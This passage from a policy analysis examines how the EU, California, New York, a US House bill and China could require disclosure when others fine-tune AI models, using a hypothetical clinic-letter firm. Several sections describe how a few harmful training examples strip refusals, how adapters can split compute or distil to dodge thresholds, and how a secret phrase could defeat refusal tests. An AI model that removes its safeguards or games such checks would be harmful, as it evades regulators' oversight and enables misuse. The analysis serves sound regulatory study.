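A compute threshold measures how much computation the adapter used, which is a poor guide to risk when a little data can do a lot of damage. Ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If each had 1,000 tokens and the training repeated them ten times, they would total only 100,000 tokens, 500 times fewer than the firm's letters. But an adapter who trained the firm's base model on 6 trillion tokens of harmless Portuguese text would become a provider.

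A FLOP threshold, however low the Commission sets it, also misses people who edit a model's weights directly or publish compressed copies, because neither requires training.

Adapters can also stay below the threshold by dividing the work. If three companies each add 30% of the original computation in turn, none becomes a provider, although together they have added 90%. The draft guidelines of April 2025 partly addressed this. According to Hacker and Holweg, an adapter would also have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its work took the combined total past 10²⁵ FLOP. The section on adapters in the final guidelines contains no such rule. An adapter could therefore add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, and still be below the one-third threshold.

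The European Commission does not require developers to count the computation used to train a model that they imitate through distillation, or the auxiliary models that score answers in reinforcement learning. A developer can thus benefit from a model that took a great deal of computation to train without adding that computation to the total. The Commission also allows estimates to be off by 30% in either direction.

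Still, a compute threshold has practical advantages that other triggers lack. An adapter can calculate the compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against invoices and logs. The European Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capability but considers it the most suitable measure for now. It says in its questions and answers on the guidelines that it chose a high threshold so that most developers could build on existing models without an excessive burden. The threshold identifies the few adapters whose work resembles building a new model, but it is much less useful for deciding who should file a short report on a model's refusals.

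### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer whose model took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the threshold with 6 × 10²⁴ more, an increase of about 6%. The EU instead compares an outsider's tuning with the original training.

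The law covers few developers who fine-tune another company's model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The most natural reading is that a small firm does not become a frontier developer by tuning someone else's frontier model. The clinic-letter firm falls outside the law on either reading, because its base model and its own tuning together used less than a hundredth of the threshold.

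SB 53 goes further than the EU in one respect, because a company's changes to its own model can require a new report. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments.

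The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Each company can choose a test that suits its models, and outsiders can criticise the choice. But a company that sets a high threshold can release a series of smaller updates without reporting on any of them.

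New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will take effect on January 1, 2027. The version passed in June 2025 would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have addressed one of the gaps in the EU's counting rules. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that largely adopt California's approach, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The public would therefore learn little from either state's law about the thousands of modified open-weight models that individuals and small firms release. California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, has no compute threshold.

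### Measuring the change in behaviour

A more direct approach is to test the model before and after the modification and require a report if it has changed enough. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines this idea and proposes two kinds of measurement.

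The first compares capability profiles. An evaluator estimates how difficult a task each model can handle in four broad cognitive domains, then adds up the differences:

d = |O₁ − A₁| + |O₂ − A₂| + |O₃ − A₃| + |O₄ − A₄|

O stands for the original model's levels and A for the altered model's. If the levels go from 3, 4, 2 and 3 to 3, 3, 4 and 3, the distance is 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it accumulates over successive changes, as long as none reverses an earlier one. An evaluator who always compared the latest version with the original would therefore notice a series of small steps in the same direction.

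The second measurement compares individual answers. Two models can get the same share of questions right while differing on which ones. A statistic called CAPA, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how far two models agree on multiple-choice questions beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually choose the same option on 90% of questions, κ is (0.900 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.71. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a tuned model whose κ fell below a set threshold would count as new.

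CAPA works best with the probability a model gives to each option, which an outsider may not be able to see. The result also depends heavily on the questions. A model that divides its probability among several options scores below 1 even against itself, so an evaluator would first have to compare the original model with itself.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do. That is a good reason to use profiles for deciding whether a model is legally new, but a weaker one for using them to learn about danger. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with little loss of ability, so the model's capability profile would probably have stayed much the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities can change while its capabilities do not, and they leave measuring propensities to future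 work. The distance between profiles also treats losses and gains alike, so a model that became worse at mathematics could score the same as one that became better at chemistry.

Comparing individual answers is more promising for a disclosure rule, because a regulator can choose the questions. If they include harmful requests, the method would detect when a modified model has stopped refusing them, which a capability profile misses. The regulator would have to keep some of the questions secret, or developers who adapt models could train them to pass.

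Testing every tuned model takes effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that are easier to measure, such as the cost of the modification, the computation used, the amount and variety of the data, and the size of the change to the weights. They do not assume that any of these works. To find out, they would have regulators take a common method, such as LoRA, vary its settings across several models and measure how the capability profiles change. If a proxy predicted the change well, the regulator could base a threshold on it. That threshold would have much better evidence behind it than the one-third rule, which is based on an expectation, but a proxy calibrated on capability profiles would still not show whether a model had stopped refusing harmful requests. The researchers also warn that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of computation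 can produce very different changes in capability.

The study sets no thresholds because it treats them as a policy choice. According to the study, a way to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model is unlikely to be available soon. Without one, the original developer cannot declare a range of modifications safe and exempt developers who adapt its model from testing them.

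### Looking for consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a second test. An adapter below the threshold would still become a provider if what they call consequence scanning, a structured review of what could go wrong, revealed a major risk from the modification. They borrow the method from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering technique that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection.

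They considered two simpler rules. One would treat all fine-tuning as substantial unless thorough tests showed that the model's risks had not materially changed, but they think many small companies could not manage such tests. The other would rely only on the amount of computation used, which they reject because even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment.

In their examples of the combined test, tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally raise no major concern, while tuning on hate speech would. Tuning on news reports that name real people would count as substantial, because the model might falsely accuse someone of a crime. The test also covers changes that don't alter the model's weights. A model that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive would pass, but one that retrieves them from a nuclear oversight agency might not.

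The clinic-letter firm would probably become a provider under this test, since the model could repeat or mix up private details about real patients.

However, consequence scanning relies on foresight, and some of the worst effects of fine-tuning are surprising. Someone reviewing Alpaca in advance would have had little reason to expect harm from it. The test therefore answers the objection about small amounts of data only when the data looks risky. To detect harm from data that looks safe, it would need to include measurements of the model before and after fine-tuning.

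The adapter also carries out the scan and benefits from finding nothing. Hacker and Holweg expect firms to arrange their affairs to avoid becoming providers, and even advise them to do so. Honest reviewers could also disagree about what counts as a major risk. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing worked examples and requiring adapters to keep the written scan, so investigators could later see what they had considered.

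### Purpose and lost safeguards as triggers

Lawmakers could also base the trigger on the purpose for which a developer offers the modified model. The AI Act already does this for complete AI systems. Someone who repurposes a general system for a listed high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little they have changed the model. According to Mayer Brown, an amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties for such uses to December 2, 2027.

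Purpose is easy to establish, because sellers describe their products. They could try to avoid the duty by describing a product vaguely, but the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 addresses this. As Mayer Brown explains, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A rule for fine-tuning could use a similar list of high-risk uses and include models tuned on medical records or offered to clinics. It would then cover the clinic-letter firm from the start, but would miss a general chatbot without refusals, because its maker may not name a purpose.

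A trigger based on lost safeguards would cover that chatbot. Whoever modified the model would put the same harmful requests to the base model and the modified one, and report if the modified model complied with noticeably more of them. If the limit were an increase of ten percentage points, GPT-3.5 Turbo tuned on Alpaca would have triggered a report, even in the versions with refusals mixed into the data. The test measures the damage whatever its cause, so it works equally well for fine-tuning, direct editing and compression.

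This rule also has drawbacks. A raw base model has no trained refusals to lose, so the rule would need a fixed standard for models built on one. Everyone who releases a tuned model would also have to run the test, although software could automate most of the testing. Lawmakers could exempt models that only sort text into fixed categories, such as Stanford's forum classifier, because they cannot give harmful instructions.

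| Trigger | How well it tracks risk | Ease of measurement | Resistance to gaming | Does the clinic-letter firm report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the original computation | Poorly for small runs | Easy, even before training | Moderate: adapters can split the work or distil | No |
| Change in capability profile | Well for broad new skills, poorly for refusals | Demanding | Moderate if outsiders run the tests | Probably not |
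| Change in individual answers | Depends on the questions | Moderate | Low if the questions are public | Depends on the questions |
| Computation plus consequence scan | Well for foreseeable risks | Moderate, but needs judgement | Low without outside review | Probably |
| Purpose | Well for use in sensitive fields | Easy | Moderate | Yes, if the list includes health care |
| Lost refusals | Well for malicious use | Fairly easy | Moderate: a secret phrase defeats it | Only if its tests show a loss |

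Purpose and lost refusals are the two triggers that complement each other best. A purpose trigger covers products whose ordinary use could hurt people, while a lost-refusals trigger covers models that have become more willing to help with harm. Neither requires a small firm to measure dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers could require a short report when either applies and reserve the EU's fuller documentation for adapters who pass the compute threshold. These triggers would still miss emergent misalignment in a model that keeps its refusals and serves no listed purpose, unless the refusal test also included some harmless questions.

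Any such rule depends on the people who adapt models being willing to apply it to themselves. A hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model from an anonymous account is unlikely to run the test. The website hosting the file is then better placed than the original developer to notice the change.

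## Dividing the duty between the original developer and the adapter

Once a modification is important enough to report, lawmakers have to decide who should report it. The adapter knows what it changed and the original developer knows how it made the base model, so neither can write a complete report alone. For most modifications, the EU's AI Act leaves the two companies to settle the matter by contract. A bill in the US Congress takes a more promising approach. The original developer would publish a full disclosure, and the adapter would link to it and report only the changes.

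### Three options for lawmakers

Williams and colleagues compare three policies. Lawmakers can regulate adapters, regulate original developers, or create no new duties and rely on guidance and tort law, under which people can sue those who harmed them. Lawmakers can also combine these policies.

| Who has new duties | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapters | Register with an authority, update the original documentation, test the modified model, repair weakened safeguards, report incidents |
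| Original developers | Test how modifications could raise risk, monitor or vet customers who tune the model, limit what they may change, share information with them |
| Nobody | Governments publish voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law applies |

If adapters have duties, a regulator can act directly against someone who has made a model more dangerous. Even a light duty, such as keeping documentation, would help regulators learn who modifies models and how. But regulators would have many adapters to supervise. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, though not all of them modify models. Some adapters would ignore a rule they did not expect anyone to enforce. If the rule required expert safety assessments, there might be too few experts to write and check them.

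Original developers are fewer and richer than adapters, and many already monitor customers and restrict modifications. However, a regulator with power only over original developers could do little about an adapter who got around their controls. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbade the parent to do. Close monitoring might mean storing customers' chat logs for long periods, and a cautious developer might ban fine-tuning altogether. Most duties on original developers are also impractical for open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines.

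Tort law does not require lawmakers to predict what will go wrong, and it penalises only harm that has occurred. But an injured person has to prove that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm, which is difficult without the developer's records. Governments can issue guidance quickly and use it to test a rule before making it compulsory. Adapters can ignore guidance, though courts may consult it when they judge whether a developer took reasonable care.

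Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now for both original developers and adapters. They propose that when governments regulate original developers, the rules should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would add duties for adapters only if modified models continued to cause enough harm to justify them.

They also outline possible duties for adapters. These would apply only if the base model was already regulated and the adapter either had knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had some other reason to think the change created an unacceptable risk. The adapter would then have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it. Regulators could exempt adapters of any model that the original developer had shown could not pose an unacceptable risk, even without safeguards.

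This plan is sensible for catastrophic risks, but it has two weaknesses as a disclosure rule. An adapter can weaken a model's refusals without knowing it, as happened with the harmless Alpaca data, and a duty that applies only to adapters who know they have done so gives them a reason not to check. Lawmakers who wait for evidence of harm also need to require basic record-keeping first, or they may never get that evidence.

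### What each side cannot see

An adapter usually knows little about the base model's training data or how the developer taught it to refuse requests. The AI Act requires original developers to share some of this with companies that build the model into their products. According to the law firm Freshfields, developers must describe how they developed the model and explain its capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. Because of the Act's open-source exemption, the clinic-letter firm might receive less information about an open-source base model than about a closed one, although it could change the open-source model more freely.

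The original developer has little reason to expect that someone will tune its general assistant on physician letters. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines the same problem in high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act requires the provider of such a system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help they will give. But a company that tunes a model through a cloud service may have a contract only with that service's provider, and may not be able to identify every other supplier.

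Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts, from the model's developer to the cloud company and then to the customer. This requires fewer agreements, but the Act contains very little about what the developer owes the cloud company, so Schnurr asks for further guidance. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, as long as they do not market their products for those uses or knowingly accept them. A model developer that did so could avoid the duty to help, and an adapter who needed its information would have to choose another base model.

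Who should receive information depends partly on how sensitive it is. Schnurr suggests publishing a model's purpose and main functions, and the version they apply to. Companies could exchange test procedures and performance figures in confidence, and send details of security weaknesses or data sourcing to a regulator or a trusted third party. For fine-tuning, this would let an original developer answer an adapter's questions without publishing instructions for defeating its safeguards. The Act does not yet provide a separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator or third party instead of the customer.

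Companies also need to tell each other about later changes. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the scores to set its alarms after the operation. The first vendor retrains its system and makes it more accurate for elderly patients, but the unchanged alarm system may now work worse because its vendor tested it with the old scores. An adapter faces a similar problem when the original developer replaces a base model, so the developer should announce new versions to adapters it can reach.

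Schnurr also points out that the provider of a high-risk system can influence who has to reassess it after a change. Customers can make the planned changes covered by the provider's first assessment without a new one, so they have to do more of the work themselves if that assessment is narrow. Original developers could similarly test common fine-tuning modifications and publish the results, although adapters would still have to test their own models.

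### Reporting by contract

An adapter whose work falls below the EU's one-third threshold does not become a provider, but the original documentation may no longer describe the modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines establish who is responsible for such a modification. Orrick infers that the original provider is responsible, unless the adapter sells the model under its own name. That inference is open to doubt because the Commission describes a model's lifecycle in terms of what the provider itself does to the model.

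If Orrick is right, the provider needs to know what adapters have changed. Two official templates, one for technical documentation and one for the public summary of training content, call for information about modified or fine-tuned models, but the Act does not require adapters to give the provider that information.

Orrick advises providers to set out the adapter's disclosure duties in their contracts with adapters. The adapter would promise to report modifications promptly, supply the necessary documentation and allow audits. It would also pay for updating the provider's disclosures and cover any fine the provider received because the adapter broke the agreement. The contract could limit what the adapter may change and state that anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes its provider.

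Such a contract could work between two large companies that already deal with each other, but it would suit the clinic-letter firm less well. An audit might expose patients' letters to the original developer, which has no medical reason to see them, and a promise to cover the developer's fines could ruin a small business. The clinics that buy the model would learn nothing from the firm's reports, which would go only to the developer. The developer would also choose the terms, so two adapters who did the same work on different base models could have quite different duties.

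Contracts are weakest for open-weight models. A licence can require a report from everyone who modifies the model, but the developer cannot tell who has modified it without reporting. Orrick also warns that extra conditions could disqualify a provider from the AI Act's open-source exemption, which depends on users being free to modify the model. The Commission allows safety terms that reasonably restrict use in fields where it would pose a significant risk, but a duty to report every modification, however harmless, is much broader.

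### Linking to the original disclosure

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would make reporting a legal duty and divide the work. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to write disclosure rules for widely used or especially capable models. Their developers would have to describe the sources of the training data, the model's purpose and known risks, its test results and the computation used.

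A company that built its model on another covered model would have less to do. It would link to the original developer's disclosure page, if that developer complied with the rules, and follow the rules only for "any significant change, retraining, or adaptation". The bill would not cover the clinic-letter firm, but a similar report from the firm might look like this:

| Subject | Original developer's page | Firm's report |
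|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources of the original data | About 25,000 physician letters, or 50 million tokens |
| Purpose | General assistant | Drafting letters for clinics |
| Computation | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Refusals | Share of harmful test requests refused | Share of the same requests refused after tuning |
| Known risks | Risks of the original model | May repeat details from patients' letters |

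The firm would not have to guess how another company trained the base model, and the original developer would not have to track thousands of adapters. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, reads Recital 109 of the AI Act, on modified models, similarly. He argues more generally that duties should follow control and foresight. This supports the division, because the firm chose the letters and could foresee that its model might repeat them.

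However, a link can mislead readers who assume the original test results still apply, so the adapter should repeat at least the refusal test on the tuned model. The bill calls for information about significant changes but leaves the details to the Federal Trade Commission.

The linked page also has to exist and stay the same. The bill exempts "fully open-source" models, a term it does not define, so an adapter who started from one might have nothing to link to. A rule for small adapters could require a short page even from exempt developers, or let adapters mark information they cannot find as unknown. Developers also update their pages and withdraw models, so the adapter should name the exact version and link to a dated copy that the developer cannot alter.

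Few adapters would have to report under the bill as written. It covers models with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models that perform well at tasks posing a significant risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The last category might include some fine-tuned models that few people use, but identifying them would require judging their capabilities.

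Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that AI companies had asked for a single federal standard to replace differing state rules. But the bill has not advanced beyond the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

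### The burden on small firms

Many startups have no lawyer on staff, and complying with a rule that penalizes incomplete or inaccurate reports can take a large share of their time and money. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that large companies can absorb this cost while startups have to divert people from their products, so disclosure rules protect the companies that already dominate the market. He also warns that startups might have to satisfy different rules in every state. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in keeping costs low for startups. He gives no figures for the cost of reporting, but he is right that fixed costs burden small companies more.

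Perault proposes a short label for base models instead. It would list the training data's cutoff date, the release date, the supported languages, the company's headquarters and links to its terms of service. It could also include scores on well-established tests. According to Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025), a16z was pitching the idea to policymakers around the country that April.

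Perault would exempt startups that fine-tune an open-source model, because they cannot reliably describe how someone else trained it. If lawmakers include them anyway, he would limit their reports to facts they know, such as test results for their own model. His concern about accuracy is a good reason for adapters to link to the original disclosure, but it doesn't justify exempting them from describing their own work.

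Readers would also learn little from the label about the risks of fine-tuning. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with little loss of ability, so labels for the original and modified models could be almost identical. One extra line giving the share of harmful requests each model refused would be far more useful.

Perault also raises a legal objection. US courts generally let the government compel commercial disclosures only if they are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. He cites two cases in which courts blocked California laws, one requiring companies to assess risks to children and another requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content. He expects courts to block rules that make AI developers speculate about future harm as well. A requirement to report how often a model refused harmful requests in tests is easier to defend than a requirement to predict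 harm, although companies could still dispute which requests count as harmful.

Lawmakers can reduce the burden by asking more of some adapters than others. Hacker and Holweg would require adapters who change a model substantially to evaluate the risks before release. Those who make minor changes would write a short internal analysis and keep documentation, but would not have to test the model before release. a16z's *What counts as an AI startup* objects that the thresholds lawmakers usually choose, based on computation or training cost, do not reflect how companies make AI today and can still cover startups. For fine-tuning, such thresholds also exempt harmful runs that use little computation or money.

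Templates are a simpler remedy. The House bill would have federal agencies publish sample guidance and a machine-readable form for small and new businesses. It would also give each one meetings with a technical adviser and three months without penalties after the rules first applied to it. Hacker and Holweg likewise suggest templates and a simplified risk review for small firms.

A shorter form for small adapters would keep them within the rule at a modest cost. Lawmakers could instead exempt firms below a minimum number of employees, which Williams and colleagues mention as one possible limit, but individuals publish many of the models that lack refusals, and a firm with five employees can sell software to hundreds of clinics. An exemption might not save small firms much either, because original developers could still demand reports, audits and compensation by contract, and small firms have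 little power to negotiate.

### Liability and the incentive to keep records

Adapters who might have to defend themselves in court have a reason to keep records even if no disclosure rule applies to them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain kinds of harm from defective products. Hacker and Holweg explain that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

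Suppose the clinic-letter firm's model writes the wrong dose and a patient falls ill after taking it. The firm's liability as a modifier depends on what "substantial" means. Hacker and Holweg argue that it should mean the same as in the AI Act, so that an adapter who becomes a provider also becomes a manufacturer. The firm would then escape liability as a modifier under the Commission's one-third threshold, but probably not under Hacker and Holweg's own test, which also includes risk. Under EU rules on consumer product safety, the test is instead whether a change created a new hazard or raised the risk in a way not foreseen in the original assessment. A small tuning run could easily do that. Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act's definition takes precedence, but courts will have to settle the question.

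If the firm does count as a manufacturer, the outcome of a case could depend on its records. The directive lets courts presume in some situations that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, and Hacker and Holweg expect this to help people injured by machine learning systems. However, a modifier is not liable for a defect in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. The firm could check this by giving the same 1,000 test cases to the base model and the tuned one. If the base model wrote the wrong dose in 30 letters and the tuned model in 31, the defect probably came from the base model. If only the tuned model made such errors, the tuning would be the likely cause. Where both contributed, Hacker and Holweg would hold both companies liable.

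The firm can make this comparison only if it has kept the tuned model and can still obtain the exact base version. Its training records would help explain any difference. A substantial modification also restarts the expiry period for claims under the directive, so a firm that repeatedly retrains its model may need to keep records for a long time.

The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data. If the firm's model revealed one clinic's patients to another, those patients would have to rely on other law, such as national tort law, where they would usually have to prove the firm was at fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes renewed calls for legislation, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability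 rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split over the idea in October.

When injured people have to prove fault, a firm's records may help them more than they help the firm. If a firm finds dangerous errors in its tuned model and sells it anyway, its test results can be used as evidence against it, so a careless firm may prefer not to test. Liability also gives adapters no reason to show anyone their records before a dispute, and someone who uploads a model anonymously has little reason to fear it.

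*Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) proposes combining liability for fine-tuners with compulsory disclosure of risks and a duty to retain records. For a small adapter, the duty to retain records is easier to justify than the duty to disclose, because storing the settings, test results and tuned weights costs little and investigators cannot reconstruct them later. Training data that contains patients' letters is harder to retain, because privacy law may require the adapter to delete the letters before the period for claims ends.

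## Reporting the data used for fine-tuning

A developer that fine-tunes a model on patients' letters and then has to delete them can still publish a description of them. The EU and California both require developers to describe their training data publicly, although the EU's rule applies to few developers who fine-tune existing models. Both rules mainly cover where the data came from and who has rights in it. This information helps copyright holders, patients and buyers, but it reveals much less about safety, partly because many of the required disclosures suit huge collections of web text better than a few thousand chosen examples.

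### What a report can ask

Fine-tuning data may come from a public dataset such as Alpaca, the developer's own files, its customers, paid workers or another AI model. A report should name the source and licence, even if the data was free. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a dataset that anyone can download may still carry terms that prohibit training on it.

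Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so readers need the exact number of examples, not just a broad range. Collection dates help readers judge whether the data is out of date. For example, a model tuned on medical letters from 2010 might suggest drugs that doctors no longer prescribe.

Personal data and customer data overlap but raise different concerns. A patient may want to know whether the clinic-letter firm trained on their records. A clinic that supplied letters may object that the model helps its competitors, even if the letters contain no names.

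If people wrote or scored the training answers, the report can state how many people did this work, what expertise they had and what instructions they followed. The instructions may matter most, because telling people to reward confident answers will produce a different model from telling them to reward caution.

Adapters should also report how well their filtering worked. The statement "We removed patients' names" describes only what the firm tried to do. If the firm adds that it checked 500 random letters afterwards and found names in 12, a reader can estimate that about 600 of its 25,000 letters still contain names.

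### The EU template

Providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a completed EU template by the time they release a model in the EU. The template covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents that a model only retrieves while answering.

| Part of the template | What the provider reports |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name, contact details and any EU representative |
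| 1.2 Model | Exact version, release date and any model it modifies |
| 1.3 Overall data | Types of data, size in broad ranges, latest collection date, languages |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, a general description of the rest |
| 2.2 Private datasets | For data licensed from rightsholders, only its existence and type; for other data, names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
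| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawlers used, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on data from users of its AI models or other services, and which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| 2.6 Other data | Anything else, such as digitised documents or examples labelled by paid workers |
| 3.1 Copyright | How the provider respects rightsholders who opt out of data mining |
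| 3.2 Illegal content | Measures to keep it out of the training data |

Small and medium-sized companies can list fewer domains: the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

A developer that modifies a model enough to become a provider reports only the data it added. It also names the original model and links to that model's summary, if one exists. A company that releases several tuned versions of its own model can likewise publish one summary for the original and a short one for each version.

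Providers that keep training a model already on the market must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary materially. A company that retrained its model every month could therefore cover six minor runs in one update.

Parts of the form work poorly for fine-tuning. Its size ranges for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so an adapter that used ten harmful examples would tick the same box as the clinic-letter firm that used 50 million tokens. Providers also have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data of that type used in training. An adapter that combined 40 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any, because each would make up 2.5%.

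The treatment of customer data is also unclear. Part 2.4 excludes customer data used "to fine-tune models for specific purposes". This exclusion makes sense for a fine-tuning service where each customer tunes a private copy. But the Commission also wants summaries to cover all sources of training data, so a company that adapts a model using its customers' files and then sells it should probably describe those files under private datasets. The template contains no such instruction, and a company reluctant to disclose the files could use the exclusion to leave them out.

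The AI Office can check whether a provider completed the form properly and order corrections, but it will not investigate the provider's training data work by work.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 covers far more developers who adapt existing models. It applies to developers who make a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. Mondaq's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used In Training AI Models* notes that "developer" includes those who substantially modify a system. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning. The law has no compute threshold, minimum company size or general exemption for open-weight models.

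The law would therefore probably cover the clinic-letter firm if it sold its tool in California. However, the statute does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a tool made only for them might be exempt. As written, the law also covers hobbyists who remove a model's refusals and publish the result, since this materially changes what the model does.

Developers must post their documentation on their own websites before releasing a system or a substantial modification. The duty began on January 1, 2026, and extends back to systems released since the start of 2022. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires a "high-level summary" that covers twelve items. It exempts three kinds of system:

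- those used solely for security and integrity;
- those used solely to operate aircraft in US airspace;
- those developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity.

The law does not state whether a developer that fine-tunes a model must describe the base model's data. It requires a description of the data "used by the developer" to train the system, which suggests that a firm fine-tuning a model on clinic letters need only describe those letters. However, it also requires a summary of the datasets used in the system's development, which, read strictly, could include the original training data. The EU's rule for modifications is clearer.

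AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) identifies the state's Unfair Competition Law as a potential means of enforcement, and Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level". A company could therefore face enforcement for giving too little detail without having known how much was enough.

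### China's standard

China's national standard GB/T 45652-2025, in effect since November 1, 2025, sets security requirements for pretraining and fine-tuning data. It is recommended, not compulsory. The standard covers how developers handle the data and how to assess whether that handling is secure, whereas the EU and California specify what developers must publish.

An adapter could follow such a standard without telling the public anything, so the standard would help an auditor more than a buyer. Adapters could also combine the approaches. For example, the clinic-letter firm could publish a short description of its letters and keep detailed records of how it collected and cleaned them.

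### The clinic-letter firm's entries

Suppose the firm obtained its 25,000 letters from 12 client clinics, removed the names with software and paid two doctors to correct 500 of them. It also had another AI model write 1,000 letters about rare illnesses. The firm uses far too little compute to count as a provider under the EU's threshold, but the table compares what it would report under each form. The first twelve rows follow AB 2013's list.

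| Subject | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | 12 client clinics | Private data from third parties |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Teaches the model to draft physician letters | Not required |
| Amount | About 26,000 letters | Less than 1 billion tokens |
| Type of data | Physician letters | Text: physician letters |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | May include copyrighted text | May include copyrighted text |
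| Purchased or licensed | Not purchased; clinics allowed the use in their service contracts | No commercial licence |
| Personal information | Yes | Yes |
| Aggregate consumer information (statistics about groups of consumers) | No | Not required |
| Cleaning and its purpose | Software removed names to protect patients | Only measures against illegal content |
| Collection period | January 2023 to December 2025 | Latest date only: December 2025 |
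| First use in development | March 2026 | Not required |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, with the name of the model that wrote it |
| Human labellers | Not required, apart from the types of labels | Doctors corrected some letters |
| Language | Not required | English |
| Base model | Not required | Name, with a link to its summary |

California's form describes the letters better, while the EU's form describes the other models involved better. If the firm had bought a commercial licence from the clinics, the EU entry for private data would contain only a "yes" and the word "text", although the firm would still describe the type of content elsewhere on the form.

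Neither form covers how many names the software missed, whether patients agreed to the use of their letters, what instructions the doctors followed, or whether the data includes harmful requests. An adapter could train a chatbot on 10,000 ordinary conversations and 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then complete both forms truthfully without mentioning the harmful examples.

A rule for fine-tuning could add a question about whether the data contains harmful requests and, if so, whether the paired answers are refusals. An honest developer could respond with little effort. The response would not reveal accidental damage of the kind Alpaca caused, so readers would still need test results.

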